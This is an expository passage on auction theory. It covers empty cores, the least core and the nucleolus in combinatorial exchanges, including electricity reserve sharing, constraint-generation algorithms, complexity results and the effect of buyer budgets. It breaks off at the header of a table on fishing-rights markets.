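#### Why the core can be empty

In Karaca and colleagues' example, three areas form a triangle with a line between each pair. No capacity is currently reserved, and the areas can reserve up to 40% of each line in steps of 10 percentage points. Under the assumed values, each pair acting alone would do best by reserving 40% of the line between them. This would be worth €0.996 to areas 1 and 2, €0.822 to areas 1 and 3, and €0.758 to areas 2 and 3.

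The pairs cannot all carry out these plans at once without losing value, because every area suffers an additional loss when both of its lines give up capacity. Reserving 40% of all three lines would produce a total value of −0.164. The best joint plan reserves 40% of the line between areas 1 and 2, 20% of the line between areas 1 and 3, and nothing on the third, and is worth 1.101. Giving each pair a balanced weight of one half produces (0.996 + 0.822 + 0.758)/2 = 1.288, which is more than 1.101, so the core is empty.

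The capacity of a line is divisible, unlike the items in the three-seller exchange, but this does not guarantee a non-empty core. The areas could carry out half of each pair's plan by reserving 20% of every line. That would be worth at least 1.288 if every area's value were concave, meaning that a mixture of two plans is worth at least their average. Because of the additional loss from using both lines, it is worth only 1.032. Karaca and colleagues note that the known guarantees of a non-empty core rely on concave values and linear constraints, which their market need not have.

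The core is never empty if the network is a star, in which every line connects a central area to an outer one. Any coalition without the centre has no lines between its members, so it is worth zero. The central area therefore plays the same role as the seller in a one-seller auction, and giving it all of V(*N*) is a core division.

#### Choosing the payments

The VCG rule does not solve the problem, because it can leave the organiser with a profit or a loss. Karaca and colleagues show that no adjustment to the rule that preserves honest bidding can fix this. Suppose two areas share one line. Area 1 reports that opening it saves either 1 or nothing, and area 2 reports that opening it costs either 1 or nothing. Opening the line creates a gain only if area 1 saves 1 and area 2 has no cost. In the family of rules that includes VCG, each area pays its reported value minus V(*N*), plus an amount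 that depends only on the other area's report.

To balance the budget, the two additional amounts must add up to 1 when there is a gain and to 0 in the other three cases. The case with a gain and the case where both reports are the opposite together use the same four amounts as the remaining two cases, so both pairs must have the same total. But the first pair must total 1 and the second 0, so no choice of amounts balances the budget in all four cases.

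Karaca and colleagues therefore give up exact incentives for honest bidding and choose payments in two steps. The first finds the smallest ε that is not negative. The second chooses among the least-core divisions by comparing payoffs with VCG payoffs:

minimise the largest value of (payoff − VCG payoff) over all areas.

Each area then pays its reported value for the chosen plan minus its payoff.

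An area is worth zero alone, and it never lowers a coalition's value by joining, because it can join without changing the shares on its lines. Karaca and colleagues prove that under these two conditions nobody has a negative payoff in the least core. So no area ends up worse off than if it had stayed away, at least according to its own bid.

For the three areas, the results are as follows, with a negative payment meaning that the area receives money.

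| | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 | Organiser keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the joint plan | 0.190 | 0.543 | 0.369 | – |
| VCG payment | −0.154 | 0.264 | 0.263 | 0.373 |
| VCG payoff | 0.343 | 0.279 | 0.105 | – |
| Least-core payment | −0.278 | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0 |
| Least-core payoff | 0.468 | 0.404 | 0.230 | – |

The smallest ε is 0.124, a third of the organiser's VCG profit of 0.373. No area can get more than its VCG payoff plus ε, and the three payoffs must add up to V(*N*), so 3ε must be at least the whole profit. At the smallest ε, every area gets exactly this maximum, so the payments return the profit to the areas in equal parts. Under the VCG rule, any two areas could gain about 0.373 by leaving together, and the new payments reduce this gain to 0.124.

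Karaca and colleagues also drew a million random sets of values and estimated that ε would not exceed 0.159, but random draws can miss the worst case. ε is 0.24 if every area has the highest values in the sampled range for using each line and the largest additional loss for using both.

#### When the least core leaves a choice

The three-area case does not test the second step, because its least core contains only one division. In the exchange with item D, seller 4 sells D to a buyer who bids 6, and the least core allows any price from 0 to 6. Sellers 1, 2 and 3 each get 2 more than their VCG payoffs. Seller 4 and the D buyer each have a VCG payoff of 6, and neither can get more. The largest gain over a VCG payoff is therefore 2 at every price, so the formula does not select a price.

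The formula appears to subtract in the wrong order. Karaca and colleagues want to limit what an area can gain by misreporting, and their bound on that gain grows as the area's payoff falls further below its VCG payoff. Minimising the largest value of (VCG payoff − payoff) would fit this aim. It would also set the price of D at 3, where seller 4 and the D buyer each get 3 less than their VCG payoff.

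Even the corrected rule can leave several prices tied. If a second buyer bids 4 for D, the least core allows any price from 4 to 6. At each of these prices, the AB buyer is 2 below its VCG payoff and neither side of the sale of D falls short by more than 2, so all these prices tie. An organiser who uses the corrected rule should therefore announce a tie-breaker before the auction. The nucleolus always selects a single price, which in this case is 5.

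#### Uncertain benefits

Operators reserve capacity before they know how much wind there will be, so V(*N*) is only a forecast at that point. Karaca and colleagues consider sharing the benefits either before or after the actual amount is known. If the areas share the expected benefits in advance, the regulator bears the risk that the actual benefits will differ. If they share the actual benefits afterward, the operators bear the risk, and the guarantees about their payoffs hold only on average.

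Neither method determines how much each power company or household receives. In the auction proposal, Karaca and colleagues calculate payments only between areas and leave the division within each area to future work. An area can therefore gain overall while some of its generators or consumers lose.

### Use in real auctions

There is no well-known case of an operating auction that sets its payments by the least core or the nucleolus. The electricity auction is a proposal, and Karaca and colleagues illustrate it with assumed values. Lindsay reports that Hoffman and Menon suggested the nucleolus for package exchanges in 2010. Their paper, *A Practical Combinatorial Clock Exchange for Spectrum Licenses*, proposes a market in which companies could buy and sell packages of licences over several rounds, with the gap between buying and selling prices narrowing each round.

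Package exchanges have been practical for decades. Lindsay describes ACE, which traders have used since 1995 to exchange emissions permits. Its prices per unit are as close to uniform as possible, provided that the budget balances and nobody loses by taking part. These prices apply only to winning bids, so non-traders receive nothing. Uniform prices are easier to explain than payments based on coalition values, but ACE's prices are not set to minimise what a coalition could gain by leaving.

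Some industries have dealt with unstable competition by restricting it. Shipping conferences are agreements that set prices and quotas for ocean carriers. Lindsay cites research by Sjostrom that interprets them as a response to a possible empty core. They first appeared in the nineteenth century and remained common throughout the twentieth.

Organisers have also accepted unstable payments when core payments were available. The FCC used the VCG rule in the last stage of its 2016–17 auction, which assigned each winner specific frequencies. According to *Fair Combinatorial Auctions*, T-Mobile and U.S. Cellular bid a total of $12.2 million for their frequencies in one area of Illinois and Wisconsin and paid nothing. Dish Network had bid about $237,000 for a block that went to U.S. Cellular. Payments of roughly that amount, about 2% of the winning bids, would have ruled out a side deal between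 Dish and the government.

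## Computing the result when coalitions are too many to list

The methods described so far for finding the least core or the nucleolus require the value of every coalition, and a market with *n* participants has 2^*n* − 1 coalitions. With 30 participants and one second per winner determination problem, computing these values would take 34 years, and each additional participant would double the time.

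Most coalitions have no influence on the result. In the three-seller exchange, three trading groups were enough to determine the least core. Solymosi (2019), in *Weighted nucleoli and dually essential coalitions*, reports that at most 2*n* − 2 coalitions determine the nucleolus of any game, but that identifying them takes as much work as computing the nucleolus. Algorithms for large markets therefore have to find the important coalitions during the computation.

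### Adding coalitions one at a time

The standard method is constraint generation, which Day and Raghavan applied to auctions with one seller and Karaca and colleagues adapted to the least core. It repeats three steps:

1. Solve the least-core program using only the coalitions found so far, with ε and all payoffs at least zero.
2. Find the coalition with the largest excess at the resulting payoffs.
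3. If that excess is above ε, add the coalition to the program and return to step 1. If the two are equal, stop.

The smallest ε that works for all coalitions lies between the program's ε and the largest excess. The program's ε cannot be above it, because leaving out constraints can only lower the minimum, and the proposed division shows that an ε equal to the largest excess is enough. When the two numbers are equal, the division is in the least core, or in the core if both are zero. Every round that does not end the procedure adds a new coalition, and there are finitely many coalitions, so the procedure eventually stops.

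Step 2 might seem to require all the coalition values again, but it is a single winner determination problem with entry charges. Anyone who joins a breakaway group gives up their current payoff, so the organiser charges them that amount for taking part and chooses the allocation that maximises

value of packages bought − reserve value of items sold − entry charges.

A seller who sells several items pays the charge only once. The maximum is the largest excess, and the participants in the chosen trades form a coalition that has it. Because the charges are never negative, adding someone to it who does not trade cannot increase the excess.

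Suppose sellers 1, 2 and 3 in the three-seller exchange start with payoffs of 6, 6 and 0, and the buyers get nothing. The entry charges are 12 for the AB trade and 6 for each of the others, which leaves 0 for AB, 4 for AC and 2 for BC. The search therefore picks the AC buyer's group. With only that constraint, the program has many solutions with ε = 0, and the solver might return seller payoffs of 10, 2 and 0.

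| Round | Payoffs of sellers 1, 2 and 3 | ε in the program | Excess of the AB, AC and BC groups | Group added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 6, 0 | 0 | 0, 4, 2 | AC |
| 2 | 10, 2, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 6 | BC |
| 3 | 4, 2, 6 | 0 | 6, 0, 0 | AB |
| 4 | 6, 4, 2 | 2 | 2, 2, 2 | none |

The procedure stops at ε = 2 after four searches. The largest excess rises from 4 to 6 during the procedure, so an increase does not indicate a mistake. Adding up the three groups' constraints also gives a short proof of the result, which anyone can check without repeating the searches.

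Day and Raghavan's version has no ε. With one seller, its payment program always has a solution because pay-as-bid payments satisfy every constraint. In their three-winner example, it starts from the VCG payments, which total 30, and needs only three searches. The first finds a group that would pay the seller 38 instead of 30, the second finds a group that would pay 40 instead of 38, and the third finds no better offer. In the three-seller exchange, a version without ε would fail in round 4 because the three groups need 15 and only 12 is available. This failure would prove that the core is empty but would not give the organiser any payments.

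The same search works for the other measures of shortfall. For the per-member version, the organiser adds the current ε to every entry charge. For the proportional version, the organiser multiplies all bids and reserve values by 1 − ε.

Karaca and colleagues report that, in practice, their algorithm needs the values of only a few coalitions, even with many areas. But the algorithm works only if each coalition's value is the solution of an optimisation problem that the search can include. This is true of the expected benefits of sharing electricity reserves, but not of the actual benefits, which come from running the markets after the wind is known. Karaca and colleagues therefore compute each area's share of the expected benefits and apply the same percentages to the actual ones. Budget limits also complicate the search by turning it into a bilevel program, in which one optimisation problem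 is nested inside another, so organisers may have to limit the size of the coalitions they consider.

### Which speed-ups work in an exchange

Each search is still NP-hard, so reducing the number of rounds saves time. *A Faster Core Constraint Generation Algorithm for Combinatorial Auctions* (Bünz, Seuken and Lubin, 2015) tests two ways to do this on simulated one-seller auctions with up to 256 items and 4,000 bids. The standard method took between 8 minutes and 3 hours on average, depending on the type of auction. Using both techniques cut this to 24–61% of the original time. In the worst single case, the new method took a third longer than the standard one.

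One technique also adds constraints from allocations that the solver finds and discards while looking for the best one, if they too would break up the proposed outcome. The technique also works in an exchange with an empty core. A discarded allocation may create less value than its participants could achieve, so its constraint may be too weak, but it is never too strong. In round 1 above, the solver might find the BC trade, with an excess of 2, before the AC trade. Adding both constraints would save a round.

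The other technique splits a rival coalition into independent parts. In an example from Bünz and colleagues, one loser bids 4 for items held by winners 1 and 2, and two other losers bid 4 each for items held by winners 3 and 4. The ordinary search treats the three losers as one coalition and requires the four winners to pay 12 in total. Splitting the coalition shows immediately that winners 1 and 2 must together pay at least 4, and winners 3 and 4 at least 8. The search then reaches the final payments of 2, 2, 4 and 4 without another round.

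When the core is empty, splitting a constraint into separate ones can give the wrong answer. Suppose an organiser combines the three-seller exchange with a second one that has the same bids but its own sellers, items and buyers. If the sellers in each exchange get 6, 4 and 2, every trading group is short by 2. But a group from the first exchange can join a group from the second, and together they are short by 4. No division can bring the largest shortfall below 4, because such pairs are worth 20 on average and can receive at most 16 on average. If the algorithm replaced each pair's constraint with a separate one for each group, the program would stay at ε = 2 and the search would keep finding the same pairs. The organiser can add the separate constraints, but must also keep the pair's constraint.

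For the same reason, the organiser cannot ignore coalitions that are worth no more than the sum of their parts. They are redundant when the core is non-empty, and a published method for sharing the costs of vehicle routes relied on the assumption that constraints redundant for the core could always be left out. Chardaire (2001), in *The core and nucleolus of games*, gave a counterexample with an empty core. Solymosi proves that the organiser can always ignore these coalitions when computing the per-member least core, which is a computational advantage. In the combined exchange, a single group of three members is short by 2 and a pair of groups with six members is short by 4, so the shortfall per member is the same.

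Day and Raghavan's program also requires winners to pay at least their VCG payments. When the core is empty, the organiser has to replace this bound with the looser limit that payoffs can't exceed the VCG payoff plus ε. Adding these limits at the start is useful if the VCG payoffs are already known. In the three-seller exchange they give 12 ≤ 8 + 6ε, so ε starts at 2/3 instead of zero.

### Why the nucleolus takes longer

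Constraint generation works as before for the first program, but in the later ones each search has to skip the coalitions whose excess is already fixed. Kern and Paulusma (2003), in *Matching Games*, point out that these include every coalition whose total payoff follows from totals already fixed, and that there can be exponentially many such coalitions.

In the exchange with item D, the first program fixes the excess of the 126 coalitions that contain either both seller 4 and the D buyer or neither of them. The search must skip these coalitions, because otherwise it would return a trading group with an excess of 2 every time and the organiser would learn nothing about the price of D.

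*Flow Games with Public Arcs* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) avoids listing the fixed coalitions by using linear algebra to check whether a coalition's total can still change. In the example, the only remaining choice is how to divide 6 between seller 4 and the D buyer. Two searches therefore cover every coalition whose total can still change, one requiring seller 4 and excluding the D buyer, and the other doing the reverse. If there are *k* independent ways to move money without changing the fixed totals, 2*k* such searches are enough.

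Lu and colleagues prove that the nucleolus can be computed in polynomial time, whether or not the core is empty, if an algorithm can quickly check whether a division is in the least core and quickly find the largest excess among coalitions that are not fixed. The coalition values must also not be extremely long numbers. Finding that excess can be difficult because a fast method for finding the largest excess among all coalitions may stop working once it has to skip the fixed ones.

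Faigle, Kern and Kuipers show in *On the computation of the nucleolus of cooperative games* that a fast search without that restriction is enough to find a least-core division with the balance of bargaining power that defines the kernel. Their method is certain to give the nucleolus if exactly one such balanced division lies in the core, which cannot happen when the core is empty.

Karaca and colleagues consider the nucleolus too slow for large reserve markets. In their 2019 paper, they instead choose the least-core division with the smallest sum of squared differences from a reference, such as the VCG payoffs. This rule always selects a single division and needs no later rounds. In the exchange with item D, it sets the price at 3, or at 5 if another buyer bids 4. The nucleolus gives the same prices in both cases, although the two rules can differ in other markets. For a large exchange, the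 least-squares rule is more practical unless the organiser has a particular reason to use the nucleolus.

### Hard and easy games

Computing the least core can be hard even when coalition values are easy to find. In a weighted voting game, each player has a weight, and a coalition is worth 1 if its total weight reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Elkind, Goldberg and colleagues show in *On the Computational Complexity of Weighted Voting Games* that checking whether the core is empty is easy, because it is non-empty only if some player belongs to every winning coalition. But finding a least-core division is NP-hard, and so is deciding whether the epsilon-core is non-empty for a given ε.

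The proof uses the problem of dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with the same sum *K*. Elkind and colleagues give each number to a player as a weight, add one more player with weight *K*, and set the threshold at *K*. If an equal split exists, the two groups and the extra player are three separate winning coalitions. One of them must get 1/3 or less, so ε is at least 2/3, and payoffs proportional to the weights achieve this. If no equal split exists, every winning coalition without the extra player weighs more than *K*, so ε can be reduced below 2/3. Calculating ε would therefore show whether an equal split exists.

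The nucleolus is also hard to compute in these games. Even deciding whether it gives a particular player nothing is coNP-hard. The difficulty of computing the least core depends on the weights being large. Elkind and colleagues give algorithms for it that are fast when the weights are not much larger than the number of players, and a fast method for approximating ε to any chosen accuracy.

Kern and Paulusma compute the nucleolus in polynomial time for a class of matching games, even when the core is empty. In these games, participants trade in pairs, each can join only one pair, and every possible pair creates the same gain. The core is empty if, for example, there are three participants and any two can trade. Kern and Paulusma note that single participants and pairs determine the nucleolus when the core is non-empty, while large coalitions are likely to matter first when the core is empty,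 as happened when the two exchanges were combined.

Lu and colleagues obtained a similar result in 2026 for networks in which players own links that can each carry one unit. Anyone can use certain public links, and a coalition is worth the amount it can send from one end of the network to the other. The core is empty if every smallest set of links that would cut off the flow includes a public one. Unlike an earlier algorithm, theirs does not require a non-empty core. If links can have different capacities, computing the nucleolus is NP-hard.

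Neither result covers package exchanges in general, where a trade can need three or more participants and winner determination is itself NP-hard.

*Faster Algorithms for the Least-Core value and the Nucleolus in Convex Games* (Maggiorano, Sosso and Stauffer, 2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for computing the nucleolus of convex games, where participants never add less to a larger coalition. The algorithm first finds a coalition whose total payoff is the same throughout the least core. Because the nucleolus lies in the least core, it gives the coalition that same total. The algorithm then splits the game into two smaller games, one for the coalition and one for everyone else, and repeats the process until each participant is alone. The paper's method for finding the smallest ε reduces the number of coalition values that need to be evaluated by a factor of *n*³ compared with the previous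 method.

*Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Computing the Nucleolus* disputes this result, arguing that consistency alone does not single out the nucleolus. This objection does not seem to invalidate the algorithm, because each step uses a total that the nucleolus must satisfy, and the last step leaves only one possibility.

Convex games always have a nonempty core, so the algorithm does not help when the core is empty. Convexity also excludes ordinary competition. If two buyers bid 8 and 10 for the same item, the higher bidder adds 10 to a coalition containing only the seller, but only 2 if the other buyer is already in it.

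### How a calculation goes wrong

If the organiser stops constraint generation early, ε will be too low. In the three-seller exchange, ε was 0 for three rounds, which might suggest that the core was not empty. The organiser can detect the error from the gap between ε and the largest excess. After three rounds, the organiser knows only that the true ε is between 0 and 4, and that the original payoffs of 6, 6 and 0 achieve 4. Publishing both limits would show how stable the payments are.

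An incomplete search is more dangerous because it can hide this gap. Suppose the solver runs out of time in round 2 after finding only the AC group, whose excess is 0. This equals the program's ε, so the procedure would stop and certify payoffs of 10, 2 and 0 as a core division, although the BC group could gain 6 by leaving. Solvers usually also give an upper limit on the value of anything they may have missed, and the organiser should compare ε with this limit instead of with the excess of the best coalition found.

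Coalition values that are too high can make a non-empty core look empty. If V(*N*) is exact and no other coalition value is wrong by more than δ, the smallest ε is wrong by at most δ.

The computed nucleolus can be wrong even when ε is correct. In the exchange with item D, the first program allows any price from 0 to 6. If the solver returns 0, the trading groups that include seller 4 also have an excess of 2. An algorithm that fixes every coalition with that excess would permanently set the price at 0, although the nucleolus price is 3. If the solver returned 6, the same mistake would set the price at 6. A result that changes with the solver or the order of the bids is a sign of this error.

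Guajardo and Jörnsten (2015), in *Common mistakes in computing the nucleolus*, found mistakes in five published examples. They trace these mainly to overlooking that a linear program can have several solutions and to neglecting duality. Duality helps because any coalition with a positive weight in a solution of the dual program has the same excess in every solution of the original program, so the algorithm can safely fix that excess.

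Rounding can undermine this safeguard. A weight that should be zero may come out as 0.000000000001, and treating it as positive can again set the price of D at 0. *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Computing the Nucleolus* also warns that the ellipsoid method, which many theoretical results rely on to solve programs with too many constraints to list, can fail or converge to a wrong answer with ordinary computer arithmetic.

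Published algorithms can also contain errors. Meinhardt's *Finding the nucleoli* argues that a method for games with more than 50 players uses a stopping rule that violates one of Kohlberg's conditions. Benedek, Fliege and Nguyen released the first open-source code for computing the nucleolus of moderately large games with *Finding and verifying the nucleolus of cooperative games* (2020), and used Kohlberg's test to verify results. The test would reject the false prices of 0 and 6 for item D.

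## When buyers have budgets

The methods so far assume that buyers can pay as much as a package is worth to them. But an airline may expect a landing slot to earn far more over the years than the airline can raise today. Bichler and Waldherr report that buyers in an exchange for fishing rights in New South Wales, Australia, were often in this position.

Budgets limit how a coalition can divide its gains, because its members divide them by paying each other. Suppose a buyer values a package at 10 but can spend only 3. The buyer can pay the sellers at most 3, and so keeps at least 7 of the value. The coalition still creates 10 but cannot divide it freely, so the single number V(*S*) no longer describes what its members can get.

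The Bondareva-Shapley test and the linear program that Bichler and Waldherr proposed in 2017 both rely on that number. Herbert Scarf proved a related theorem in 1967 for games in which members cannot freely transfer payoffs. The theorem guarantees a nonempty core if the game meets a balance condition, but a game that fails the condition may have one too. Bichler and Waldherr add that Scarf's algorithm requires a fixed payoff for every member of every coalition, whereas payoffs in an exchange with budgets depend on the prices.

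The organiser also can't choose the allocation first and the payments afterwards. In one of Bichler and Waldherr's examples, two buyers want one item each. One values an item at 10 but has a budget of 1, and the other values an item at 9 and has no budget limit. Seller 1's reserve value is 0 and seller 2's is 4. The best allocation matches the buyer with the budget limit to seller 1 and the other buyer to seller 2, for a gain of 10 + 9 − 4 = 15.

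Under this allocation, seller 1 receives at most 1 and the richer buyer pays at least 4. They would both do better by trading with each other at a price of 2. The stable outcome is for seller 1 to sell to the richer buyer at a price between 1 and 4. The poorer buyer then cannot afford seller 2's item, so the total gain is only 9, which is 6 less than the maximum. Without budgets, every core outcome achieves the maximum total value.

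### An exchange that budgets make unstable

Budgets can also empty a core completely. In another of Bichler and Waldherr's examples, sellers 1 and 2 own items A and B, which they do not value themselves. Two buyers have these values and budgets:

| | A alone | B alone | A and B | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Buyer 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

If budgets did not matter, buyer 1 could pay each seller 4. That outcome would be in the core, because buyer 2 would not pay more than 4 for either item. With the budgets, some group can block every outcome:

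- If buyer 1 buys both items, the sellers share at most 3, so one of them gets at most 1.5. Buyer 2 can offer that seller 1.75, which makes both of them better off.
- If buyer 2 buys one or both items, the sellers share at most 2. Buyer 1 can pay them 3, divided so that each gets more than before, and still gain 7.
- If nobody trades, either buyer can arrange a deal that benefits everyone in it.

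Buyer 1 has the larger budget but needs two sellers, while buyer 2 has to attract only one of them. To keep both sellers, buyer 1 must pay each of them the 2 that buyer 2 could offer, for a total of 4. If buyer 1 had a budget of 4, it could do this and the core would not be empty.

### Markets where budgets do no harm

The example combines package bids with several sellers. If the two sellers merged, they could sell both items to buyer 1 for any price from 2 to 3. Buyer 2 could not offer more than 2, so the outcome would be stable.

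The same reasoning works for any auction with one seller. Bichler and Waldherr (2018) cap each bid at the bidder's budget and choose the allocation with the highest capped total. If the winners pay their capped bids, no group of buyers can offer the seller more, so no coalition can make all its members better off.

This argument uses the definition of blocking from the start of the report, under which every member of the coalition has to gain. The outcomes that no coalition can block in this sense form the weak core. The strong core also excludes an outcome if some coalition could make one member better off and none worse off. When money is divisible and budgets do not bind, the two cores are the same, because the member who gains can share a little with the others. They can differ when budgets bind, because a buyer who has already spent the whole budget has no money left to share.

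*Core-Stability in Assignment Markets with Financially Constrained Buyers* (Batziou, Bichler and Fichtl, 2022) describes two buyers who value a single item at 6 and 10 and each have a budget of 1. Either buyer can get the item for 1, and both outcomes are in the weak core because the seller cannot get more. But the strong core is empty because the seller could always sell to the other buyer for the same price, and that buyer would gain. *Tract housing, the core, and pendulum auctions* (Mackenzie and Zhou, 2022) gives a similar example in which two buyers value a house at 100 and have no money.

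The weak core is the more useful standard here, since a seller has little reason to switch for no gain. However, it does not determine which buyer should win. Bichler and Waldherr add a second step, which chooses the allocation with the highest true value among those with the highest capped total. In the example, this gives the item to the buyer who values it at 10.

Batziou and colleagues note that earlier research also guarantees a core outcome with several sellers if each owns one item and each buyer wants only one. Finding the core outcome with the highest total value is still NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Their ascending auction always ends in the core, but the auctioneer sometimes has to exclude a buyer from an item without knowing which choice is best. The auction finds the best core outcome if no such decision comes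 up, but otherwise the total value can be arbitrarily low.

Mackenzie and Zhou study the case where all items are identical, such as similar houses on a suburban estate. They define the bilateral weak core as the set of weak-core outcomes in which money passes only between buyers and sellers who trade with each other, and they prove that it is never empty in this case.

Mackenzie and Zhou describe these outcomes by imagining a price that everyone faces but that some people respond to slightly late. Suppose one house is for sale and two buyers, each with a budget of 1, want it. One of them buys it at a price of 1. The other would gladly have paid 1 too, but by the time they respond, the price has risen just above their budget.

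Banning side payments excludes nothing from the weak core if money is divisible, but it can exclude outcomes if payments must be in whole units. Suppose two buyers each value a house at 2. One of them could pay the other 1 in return for nothing and then get the house for free. No group can make every member better off by a whole unit, so this outcome is in the weak core, even though the first buyer could refuse to make the payment. The bilateral version excludes this outcome.

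None of these guarantees covers an exchange in which buyers need packages from several sellers, so the organiser needs a way to relax the core.

### What each member can gain

Bichler and Waldherr define the epsilon-core as the set of outcomes where no coalition can improve every member's payoff by more than ε. The total-shortfall version used earlier instead adds up the members' gains, which makes sense only if they can share them.

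In the example, suppose buyer 1 buys both items. Then one seller gets at most 1.5, and buyer 2 can pay that seller 2. The seller would gain at least 0.5 and buyer 2 would gain 2, so ε must be at least 0.5. If buyer 1 pays each seller 1.5, an ε of 0.5 is enough, because buyer 2 cannot pay either seller more than 2 and no other group can make all its members better off.

Selling to buyer 2 cannot reduce ε any further. The sellers would then share at most 2, and buyer 1 could offer them at least 1 more, a gain of at least 0.5 each if they split it equally. The smallest ε is therefore 0.5.

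The same payments look very different under the total-shortfall version. Buyer 2 and one seller can create 4 but now get only 1.5, so their excess is 2.5. Without budgets, they could split this equally and gain 1.25 each. With a budget of 2, buyer 2 cannot raise the seller's gain above 0.5, however much buyer 2 would gain.

If a private contract costs 0.6 in cash, the deal fails, because the seller wants more than 1.5 and that leaves buyer 2 with less than 0.5 for the contract. The excess of 2.5 makes this deal look much more likely than it is. But if the contract takes only buyer 2's own time, worth 1, the deal can still go ahead at a price of 1.75. An ε of 0.5 is therefore a good guide if leaving costs money or burdens every member, but not if a buyer with plenty to gain can put in all the time or effort required.

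If budgets do not bind, a coalition can share its gain equally, and Bichler and Waldherr's condition becomes the per-member condition from earlier. Their program pays only participants who trade. In the three-seller exchange, this restriction raised the smallest total shortfall to 3, or 1 per member of a trading group, so the smallest ε is 1.

With budgets, outcomes with very different total values can have the same ε. Suppose buyer 2 buys both items for 1 each. Buyer 1 could then pay each seller 1.5, a gain of 0.5 for each seller. Buyer 2 could also drop one seller and pay the other 1.5, so that buyer 2 and the remaining seller each gain 0.5. The smallest ε is again 0.5, but this outcome creates a value of only 4, while selling to buyer 1 creates 10.

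Bichler and Waldherr's 2022 program avoids this by choosing the outcome with the highest total value among those that satisfy a given ε. Their 2018 paper also suggests minimising ε instead, or giving weight to both aims. Minimising ε alone can greatly reduce total value. If buyer 1's budget were 2.9 instead of 3, selling to buyer 1 would require an ε of 0.55, while selling both items to buyer 2 for about 0.97 each would require only 0.48. Minimising ε would therefore give up 6 in total value to reduce the possible gain from leaving by 0.07. It is better to decide how much instability is acceptable first, then maximise total value within that limit.

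### A search within a search

Bichler and Waldherr find the outcome with a two-level program. The upper level chooses an allocation and payments to

maximise total value, subject to the buyers' budgets, individual rationality and *d* ≤ ε.

Here *d* is the optimal value of the lower-level problem, which is to choose a coalition, trades and prices that maximize the smallest gain among the coalition's members. Setting ε to zero tests for the core.

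The algorithm alternates between the two levels, much like ordinary constraint generation, except that the allocation can change as well as the payments. In the example with ε = 0, it could run as follows:

1. The upper level sells both items to buyer 1 and pays the sellers 3 and 0.
2. The lower level finds that buyer 2 could pay seller 2 a price of 2, a gain of 2 for both. To prevent this, seller 2 must get at least 2.
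3. The upper level changes the payments to 1 and 2. Buyer 2 could now pay seller 1 a price of 2, so seller 1 must also get at least 2.
4. The two conditions require 4, but buyer 1 has only 3. The algorithm rules out this allocation and tries those with lower total value.
5. Buyer 1 and the two sellers block every sale to buyer 2, and some group also blocks the outcome without trade. No allocation remains, so the core is empty.

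This problem is harder than winner determination. A computer can quickly add up the value of a proposed allocation, but checking that an outcome is stable requires the NP-hard search for a blocking coalition. The organiser has to repeat this search for different allocations and payments.

Bichler and Waldherr prove that finding the best core outcome, or showing that there is none, is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in a large class of problems about whether some choice works against every possible reply. In the exchange, the choice is an outcome and the replies are the deals that coalitions could make.

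The proof starts from a logic puzzle in which one person sets some variables to true or false and wants a formula to be true however someone else sets the rest. It translates the puzzle into an exchange in which the winners of certain items represent the settings. A core outcome with a specified total value exists exactly when the first person can succeed. Finding such an outcome would be hard even if the organiser could instantly check whether any given outcome was stable.

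The difficulty also depends on items being indivisible. Bichler and Waldherr note that with divisible items, the two-level problem has no yes-or-no variables and is only known to be NP-hard. The problem also becomes easier if only pairs of one buyer and one seller can leave. A single integer program (a linear program with some whole-number variables) can then include a condition for every pair and find the best outcome.

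### Considering only small coalitions

To handle larger markets, Bichler and Waldherr suggest ignoring large coalitions. They call an outcome *n*-coalition stable if no coalition of at most *n* members can make all its members better off. Here *n* is a limit the organiser chooses, not the number of participants in the market.

They argue that large groups are hard to organise and their members would struggle to find a profitable deal. The organiser can start with a low limit on coalition size and raise it each time the algorithm finds a stable outcome. If no outcome is stable even against small coalitions, the core must be empty.

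However, the limit restricts who can leave but not how much they could gain. In the example, suppose buyer 2 gets item A for free. This outcome is stable against coalitions of two, because buyer 2 already pays nothing and buyer 1 needs both sellers. But buyer 1 could pay each seller 1.5, and all three would gain at least 1.5. The payments of 1.5 each, which give the smallest ε, let pairs gain a little but rule out this larger gain. They also lead to a value of 10 rather than 4.

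Bichler and Waldherr's 2018 experiments with simulated airport slots suggest that such larger coalitions are common. In the largest markets, with 11 airlines and 24 slots, they found 48 outcomes that were stable against coalitions of up to five members, but only eight of these were stable against all coalitions. An organiser who relies on a limit of five therefore needs good reason to believe that larger coalitions cannot form.

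### Tests on airport slots and fishing rights

The 2022 paper tests the algorithm on two kinds of market. In the airport markets, eight airports sell 40 or 80 slots, and each airline wants one pair of slots at two different airports. The values come from a standard generator of test auctions. Each airline's budget is a random amount between 50% and 100% of its highest value. Bichler and Waldherr created eight markets of each size and gave the algorithm ten minutes per market.

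The following table shows how many of the eight markets the algorithm solved for the full core, with the average time in brackets.

| Airlines | 40 slots | 80 slots |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 (3 seconds) | 8 (16 seconds) |
| 25 | 8 (98 seconds) | 2 (294 seconds) |
| 40 | 6 (223 seconds) | 0 |
| 50 | 5 (426 seconds) | 0 |

Every market that the algorithm solved had a core outcome, but it left 27 of the 64 markets unsolved. With a two-hour limit, it also found core outcomes for the other three markets with 50 airlines and 40 slots, and for six of the eight with 40 airlines and 80 slots. It still solved none of the largest markets.

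The core can be empty in such markets. In the smaller tests from 2018, which used four airports and budgets that could be as low as zero, it was empty in eight of the 150 markets with six slots, but in none of the solved markets with 12 or more slots. The tests do not show how many of those eight markets would have had an empty core without budgets.

Limiting the size of coalitions made the 2022 markets much easier to solve. With 50 airlines there are about 2 × 10¹⁷ possible blocking coalitions, but only 653,100 of them have five members or fewer. In all 64 markets, the algorithm found outcomes stable against coalitions of up to five members, usually in less than two minutes. Bichler and Waldherr also raised the limit step by step in the markets with 40 or 50 airlines. In the unsolved markets, the limit reached an average of at least 23 members with 40 slots and about eight with 80 slots.

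The fishing markets are based on the New South Wales exchange for catch shares, which are rights to catch a certain amount of a type of fish in a region. Some fishers wanted more shares, while others wanted to sell all their shares and leave the industry. In the simulated markets, each seller offers all its shares as one package. Buyers state a minimum and a maximum quantity for each of two types of share and can buy from several sellers.

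| Buyers | Sellers | Solved, out of 8 | Core outcome found | Core empty |
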